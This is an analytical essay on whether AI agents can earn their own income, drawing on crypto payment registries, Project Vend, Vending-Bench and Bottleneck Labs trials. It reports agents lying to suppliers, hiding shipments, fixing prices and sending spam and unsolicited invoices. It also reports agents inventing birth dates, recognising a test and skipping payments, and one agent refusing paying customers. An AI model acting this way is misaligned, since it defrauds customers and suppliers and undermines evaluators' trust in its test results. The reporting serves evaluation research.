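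Stripe's *x402* describes how an agent pays for a page or service. The agent requests it, and the server replies with the code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent pays and repeats its request with proof of authorisation. An intermediary then settles the payment on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions.

Stripe introduced a preview of its own version in February 2026, according to ForkLog (2026). According to Stripe's *Machine payments*, the seller needs a Stripe account, and Stripe reviews each request to accept stablecoins. An agent can therefore buy from a Stripe seller without a Stripe account, but to sell through Stripe it would need a person to pass the identity checks.

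An agent could instead take stablecoins directly into its own wallet. If it found a server company that accepted them, it might never need a bank. Allen and colleagues note that financial rules have mostly applied where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and an agent like this could avoid that exchange.

But Allen and colleagues reject the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment, which programs can also do through ordinary financial companies. It doesn't stop whoever runs the agent's server from switching the agent off. Some of the survey's authors work for cryptocurrency companies, and industry partners helped fund it, so their scepticism here is more persuasive than praise would have been.

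This is a good answer to the claim that a wallet lets an agent survive on its own, but it doesn't show that the agent can't get paid. According to the survey, blockchain payments can be harder to block than ordinary ones.

Stablecoins also have a bottleneck, because a handful of companies issue most of them. Two of them, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when authorities request it under sanctions. That would be a serious problem for an agent run by a sanctioned group, but probably not for one that writes ordinary web articles.

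Finding someone who will pay is harder than receiving the money. The software sellers who turned to Bitcoin in 2012 could receive it easily enough, but that didn't save their businesses. A content farm that accepts only stablecoins has a similar problem, because the brands advertising on its pages pay through ad agencies and ad exchanges and have no reason to send money to a stranger's wallet.

### Two cents a month

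x402 has a registry where sellers list services that accept its payments. On August 21, 2026, the whole registry was reviewed by a developer in Poland who had also set up an agent to pay for its own server. The 15,155 listings had total sales of about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68% of that, and the median listing made two cents a month.

Excluding the gift cards, more than 15,000 listings on the registry earned about $10,000 in total, an average of 68 cents each. The OpenLife agent sami had a budget of about $900 a month, so those sales would have supported 11 agents like it if sellers had no other costs. A seller earning the median two cents a month would need more than 40 years to reach $10, the amount at which Google starts asking for identification.

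Gift cards may be popular because they let people or agents with stablecoins shop in ordinary stores. If so, the network's most successful service is mainly a way to spend money outside the network.

The figures come from one person's count of a single month and leave out payments to sellers who aren't in the registry. They also don't show how many of the listings belong to agents. A company selling weather data can accept x402 payments too, so agents probably earned even less than these totals.

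The median is low partly because it is cheap to add a listing and keep it up, as the free-entry model predicts. But the total was also tiny, which suggests a shortage of buyers. On OpenTask, another marketplace, the developer found 290 agents offering services but no contracts in the marketplace's history.

The registry also wasn't growing at the end of the summer. It had 14,441 listings on August 31, about 5% fewer than ten days earlier. Ten days is too short to establish a trend, since hundreds of listings appeared and disappeared each day. A few large customers could also multiply the sales in a month.

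### What an agent can collect by itself

An agent with no operator, no forged papers and nobody lending it an identity would have these options:

| Source of income | Who has to pass the checks | Can the agent collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ads through AdSense | The payee | No |
| YouTube's payout programme | The creator, who also needs AdSense | No |
| Card payments through Stripe | The company's representative and owners | No |
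| x402 payments through Stripe | The seller, as for cards | No, though it can be a buyer |
| Stablecoins sent to its own wallet | Nobody, unless the payer asks | Yes, but few people are buying |

The first two rows cover most of content farms' income. Smaller ad networks may require less information about site owners, and one that paid stablecoins to anonymous sites would open some of this income to agents. But it would have to persuade advertisers to buy space on sites whose owners it couldn't identify, and many advertisers have recently worked to avoid made-for-advertising (MFA) sites.

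An agent running a farm could also charge AI companies when their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, read its site. Allen and colleagues mention that Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites, already lets site owners do this. If an agent could collect one cent a page in its own wallet, it would have to sell 90,000 page views a month to match sami's budget, and the AI companies could use their own models to write similar pages instead.

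## What agents told to make money have earned and done

The developer in Poland who counted the x402 listings was looking for buyers so that an AI agent could pay for itself. In August 2026 the developer had given the agent that one job, along with a server and a wallet holding 21.5 USDC, a stablecoin worth a dollar a unit. A month later the wallet held 22.61 USDC, according to the developer's appeal for money on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects. The agent had made $1.11. The developer estimates that the server costs about $10 a day, or roughly $300 for the month, so the agent covered about 0.4% of that cost.

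The agent didn't seem bad at the work. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are tasks and contests that people had posted with a reward, and nobody rejected any of them. It came first twice, once against 128 people. All its income came from these bounties, and it sold nothing. Two first places are hard to reconcile with an income of $1.11, so either the prizes were tiny or some of the money hadn't arrived.

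The income figure is more reliable than most because the wallet is public and the developer reads the balance from the blockchain. (The developer's spreadsheet had already been wrong once.) But the figure covers only one agent for one month, and the developer admits that a better agent might have done better.

### A shop with customers down the hall

Customers were easy to find in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee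 and acted as the wholesaler.

Claudius lost money, mostly by being too obliging. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

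Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, but this helped less. Seymour Cash approved about eight lenient deals for each one it refused. In one message about a $15,000 sales target, it miscalculated the remaining amount by about $64.

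Anthropic's shop is the best-documented case of an agent running a real business without regular losses, but people helped a lot. They stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and got the agents out of bad deals. In one case, both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Anthropic reports the shop's margins but not the cost of running the models, so the shop may not have covered that cost.

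Less friendly customers did more damage at the Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic installed another machine. Journalists there talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also tests agents on a simulated vending business. Petersson (2025) introduced the first version in *Vending-Bench*, partly because an AI system would need to acquire money in many scenarios where it becomes dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model forgot orders or misread a delivery schedule in some runs, and it rarely recovered.

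The current version is harder. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and one simulated year, charges it $2 a day for its spot, and includes suppliers who cheat or go out of business. Nobody helps the agent, and its instructions state that only its final bank balance counts. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave these average results:

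| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Gain after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

If the money were real, all three would easily support themselves. GPT-6 Sol made about $38 a day, more than the $30 a day that the OpenLife agent sami had to live on. But the simulation supplies the customers, so the agent never has to persuade anyone to visit its machine. Sales depend on things like price, season and weather.

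Some of the agents cheated. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. But Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money, never lied.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530 over four games, ahead of Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. None of these models fixed prices. Opus 5.5's predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

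An agent that recognises a simulation may look less honest, or worse at business, than it would be in a real shop. Slides from an Andon Labs talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), quote Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The newer Fable 5.2 also recognised the test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元. It remembered details from the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the bulk discounts, and it came 12th.

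### Twenty-four hours with a real company

In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol an existing company whose one product was GutCheck, an iPhone diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome. According to the lab's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent, called Saul, had 24 hours, $350, an email address and full control of a Mac. The lab had set up its accounts in advance. Saul brought in no new revenue, and the app went from 61 users to 66.

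It made some sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple or Meta. It then ordered 50 paid testers for $99.50 and set up the campaign to give them a reason to buy the app, so the company was paying people to become its customers. It also sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app.

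Saul was more polite to one outsider, Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for patients. It asked him whether it could promote the app on the group's forum, and he agreed. A bot check blocked Saul from the forum, so it asked Roberts to post the message himself, and he did. In the last 12 hours Saul changed the app's price six times and finally made it free.

The lab reported a loss of $447 in its headline, but Saul's balance fell from $350 to $250.50, a drop of only $99.50, which was the price of the testers. The other $347.50 was probably the cost of running the model, which processed more than 320 million tokens (fragments of words) of input. The lab also added cash and model costs together for its next trial. If it did so here, each of the five new users cost about $89.

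### Seven agents and 2,797 emails

In the next trial, seven agents earned nothing in 72 hours. Each ran on a different model and had $300, a bank account, a Stripe account and an inbox. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 real visitors. Bottleneck Labs excludes from their earnings $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself.

The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold checks of public software projects. It emailed the projects' owners free reports until its email service limited it, then paid for a second service, which blocked it too. It then used Stripe, which emails invoices to customers itself, to send 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to people who hadn't ordered anything. In its reasoning, the agent called this way around the email limits "a legitimate workaround for delivery". The lab stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices after people complained.

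Grok 4.5 chose to rewrite résumés, because job seekers would pay for help immediately. It collected 373 email addresses from a job-seeking thread on the forum Hacker News, where one person complained of getting about three emails a day. Other agents did very little, and the one running on Meta's Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

Even so, the agents were expensive. They spent about $360 in cash, and running their models cost another $2,800, or about $133 a day per agent. At Google's illustrative rate of $6 per thousand page views, a content farm would need about 22,000 views a day to cover one agent's model costs.

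### Fifteen businesses, twelve sales

Andon Labs started a larger trial on November 30, 2026. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real businesses, five for each of three models. Each business had $1,000, and the agents had to think of the business ideas themselves. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, agents couldn't contact strangers uninvited, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They were also supposed to manage without human help, although GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times.

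| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on ads and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too literally. Andon Labs says Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. The lab attributes that conclusion more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

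Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013 in total, so they spent about $1,711, or $155 per sale. The average sale brought in $63. The business with the highest revenue, which sold same-day funeral programmes, took in $338 from two orders and still lost $503.

All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads, so to make a profit Fable, like a made-for-advertising (MFA) site, had to buy visitors for less than they brought in. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to cover what Fable spent.

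That calculation leaves out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. If each business cost as much to run as Bottleneck Labs' agents did, the total would be about $6,400, more than twice the $2,742 the 15 businesses lost.

The agents behaved better than Bottleneck's. Gemini twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form and promised customers things it didn't have yet. Fable refused to give a false date of birth.

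### Diaries and the guides they sell

Operators' diaries cover more agents but are weak evidence, because the agent often writes the diary and nobody checks the figures. In *I'm an AI Agent That Tried to Earn $100 in Bitcoin*, Colony-0 reports earning $1.85 in five days. It had built 37 tools and sold one. In *I'm Running 20 Businesses With AI*, Vasquez MyGuy sent 53 emails to strangers in its first week and earned nothing.

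*Case File #0781* describes a group of agents that went through 781 rounds of work and tried at least 13 ways of reaching customers without earning a dollar. It attributes this to identity checks, including one for Google Search Console, a free tool for website owners. That can't be the whole explanation, since Google lists many sites whose owners have never used the tool.

noopy420 found a marketplace where 308 agents offered 714 services. Many bid a dollar or less for a job, and there were hardly any buyers. A more cheerful post, which appears to be about the same agent, is by Volner, in *How an AI Agent Earned Its First Crypto*. It describes an agent that started with $50 and built a "$5,850 revenue pipeline". A pipeline is money that somebody hopes to receive, so this figure shouldn't be compared with anyone's income.

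Some agents sell advice on running agents. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the diary of an agent called Tally, which has $100 and 60 days to bring in $10,000. A person set up its accounts. Tally sells a $39 guide to running an agent the way it is run, and would have to sell 257 copies to reach its target. By the end of its second day, it had 24 visitors and no sales. It had also found another agent that sold similar guides and still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

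Published results can make agents look more profitable than they are. Suppose 1,000 people each give an agent $100. If 990 of the agents lose all of it and 10 each make a $200 profit, the average result is a loss of $97. But if only the ten winners write about it, readers will see only $200 profits. Winners who sell courses may also overstate their profits.

Other pressures make agents look worse. Someone with a profitable agent has reason to keep quiet, as Davis learned when scores of people copied his sleep videos. Spam and fake invoices also make better headlines than a small profit. People can also make money from failure. Tally's guide comes with weekly notes on what went wrong, and the developer in Poland is asking for $8,000, about 7,000 times what the agent made, to continue measuring.

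Each known success has a limitation. The costs of Benavides's blogging agent are unknown, sami's only payment covered less than two days of its budget, and Project Vend's second phase had staff on hand and customers in the same building.

There is even less evidence about agents that run content sites alone. Besides Benavides's agent, there is noopy420, which published 26 articles in a month on dev.to, the programmers' site that banned sami. Its diary includes counts of readers' reactions to them. None of these agents has shown a profit from publishing, and none has released several months of accounts for an ad-funded site.

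### Was it skill, or finding buyers?

The agents did best when someone else supplied the customers. In Vending-Bench 2, the software supplies them, and the leading models make thousands of dollars. In Project Vend, the agents had an office full of customers. Sonnet 3.7 still lost money there, so the obstacle at that point was a lack of skill. Newer models with better tools and procedures mostly stopped losing money. Agents that had to find their own customers lost money in every trial.

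This suggests that finding buyers is now the main obstacle for an agent selling something simple. The wallet agent won a contest against 128 people but had no customers. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents attracted only 11 visitors, too few to show whether anyone would have wanted what they were selling.

But finding buyers also takes skill. Fable could pay for clicks like any other business, but it turned fewer than half as many of them into sales as a person typically would. The products may have been worse, the pages less convincing, or the ads shown to the wrong people. Skill also matters more when the work is harder. Agents fail most of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, even though every job is given to them.

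Separately, Saul had money for ads but couldn't log in to the platforms that sell them, and a better sales pitch wouldn't have solved that. This supports the gatekeeper view, although the lab caused some of the trouble itself. One of Saul's payment cards failed because of a fault the lab hadn't tested for.

A content farm needs readers rather than buyers, so we can learn little about content farming from three-day trials. OpenLife's agents had about twelve weeks and still got little response to their posts, but they weren't trying to run an efficient farm. A better test would be to give an agent a website that already has readers and see whether the agent could keep them and cover its costs.

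### Did anyone tell them to send spam?

Neither of Bottleneck Labs' prompts, as published, mentions spam, but instructions can still push an agent towards it. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) gives Saul's full orders, which said that this was the company's last chance, that it would close for good unless revenue and users grew significantly within 24 hours, and that any money left over would count for nothing. Under those orders, paying 50 people to use the app is fairly logical. *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (Human Resources Director, 2026) also points to bad incentives in its account of Cass, an agent in an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry.

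The orders explain only part of the agents' behavior. Bottleneck Labs sums up its instruction to the seven agents as "Make as much money as you can, starting now". Qwen and Grok emailed hundreds of strangers, while Muse was mostly idle. Each model had only one run, so some of this difference may be chance, but Vending-Bench shows a similar difference over several runs. There, Opus 5 joined cartels in every game it played, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

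That points to how companies train their models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) argues that models misbehave when training has rewarded it, then find a way to see the behaviour as acceptable. Qwen's reasoning fits this. Qwen considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided it was "a legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already had a free report.

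An explicit rule may be enough to prevent spam. Andon Labs banned uninvited messages in its trial of 15 businesses, and Faisal reports none. But those agents had less need for email because they could also buy Google ads, while Saul had no equivalent. No such rule stopped the iLands agents, and the founder says they emailed strangers without being told to. Email may be the easiest channel because an agent with an inbox can write to anyone without passing a check for bots.

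The spam was mostly unprompted, in that nobody asked for it, but fairly predictable. An agent with a deadline, an inbox and no rule against spam is likely to try email once other channels are closed.

The 2,797 spam emails produced no sales, but the true rate could still be as high as about one sale per thousand emails. At $49 a sale, the price of Qwen's cheapest invoices, that would bring in about 5 cents per email, probably more than it costs to send one. An operator who doesn't mind complaints might therefore keep trying.

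### The trials side by side

Income in this table is money from customers or bounties, except in the simulation, where it is the gain in the agent's balance.

| Trial | Model and duration | Starting money | Human help | Income | Cost | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet agent, August 2026 | Model not named, one month | $21.50 | Developer supplied the server and wallet | $1.11 | About $300 for the server | No misconduct reported |
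| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7, about a month | Cash for stock | Staff restocked and acted as wholesaler | Less than it spent | Stock and labour; model cost not given | Gave discounts, invented a payment account |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, several months | Continued from the first phase | Staff stocked shelves, approved purchases and fixed bad deals | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Model cost not given | Nearly signed an illegal contract |
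| Vending-Bench 2 (simulation) | GPT-6 Sol, one simulated year | $500 | None | $13,928 | $104 for the model | Lied to suppliers, kept unpaid goods |
| Bottleneck Labs, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 hours | $350 | Lab supplied the app and accounts | $0 | $447, probably including the model | Paid for users, sent spam |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | Seven models, 72 hours | $300 each | Lab supplied the accounts and stopped two agents | $0 | About $3,160, including the models | Spam and $12,431 in unsolicited invoices |
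| Make Me a Million-Bench | Three models, 77 hours | $1,000 for each of 15 businesses | Officially none | $826 | About $3,570 before model costs | False birth dates, promises it couldn't yet keep (Gemini) |
| Colony-0 | Model not named, five days | $0 | Creator supplied the server | $1.85 | Not given | Hundreds of posts |
| Running Unattended | Model not named, first two days | $100 | A person set up the accounts | $0 | $0 spent; model cost not given | Rules forbid spam |
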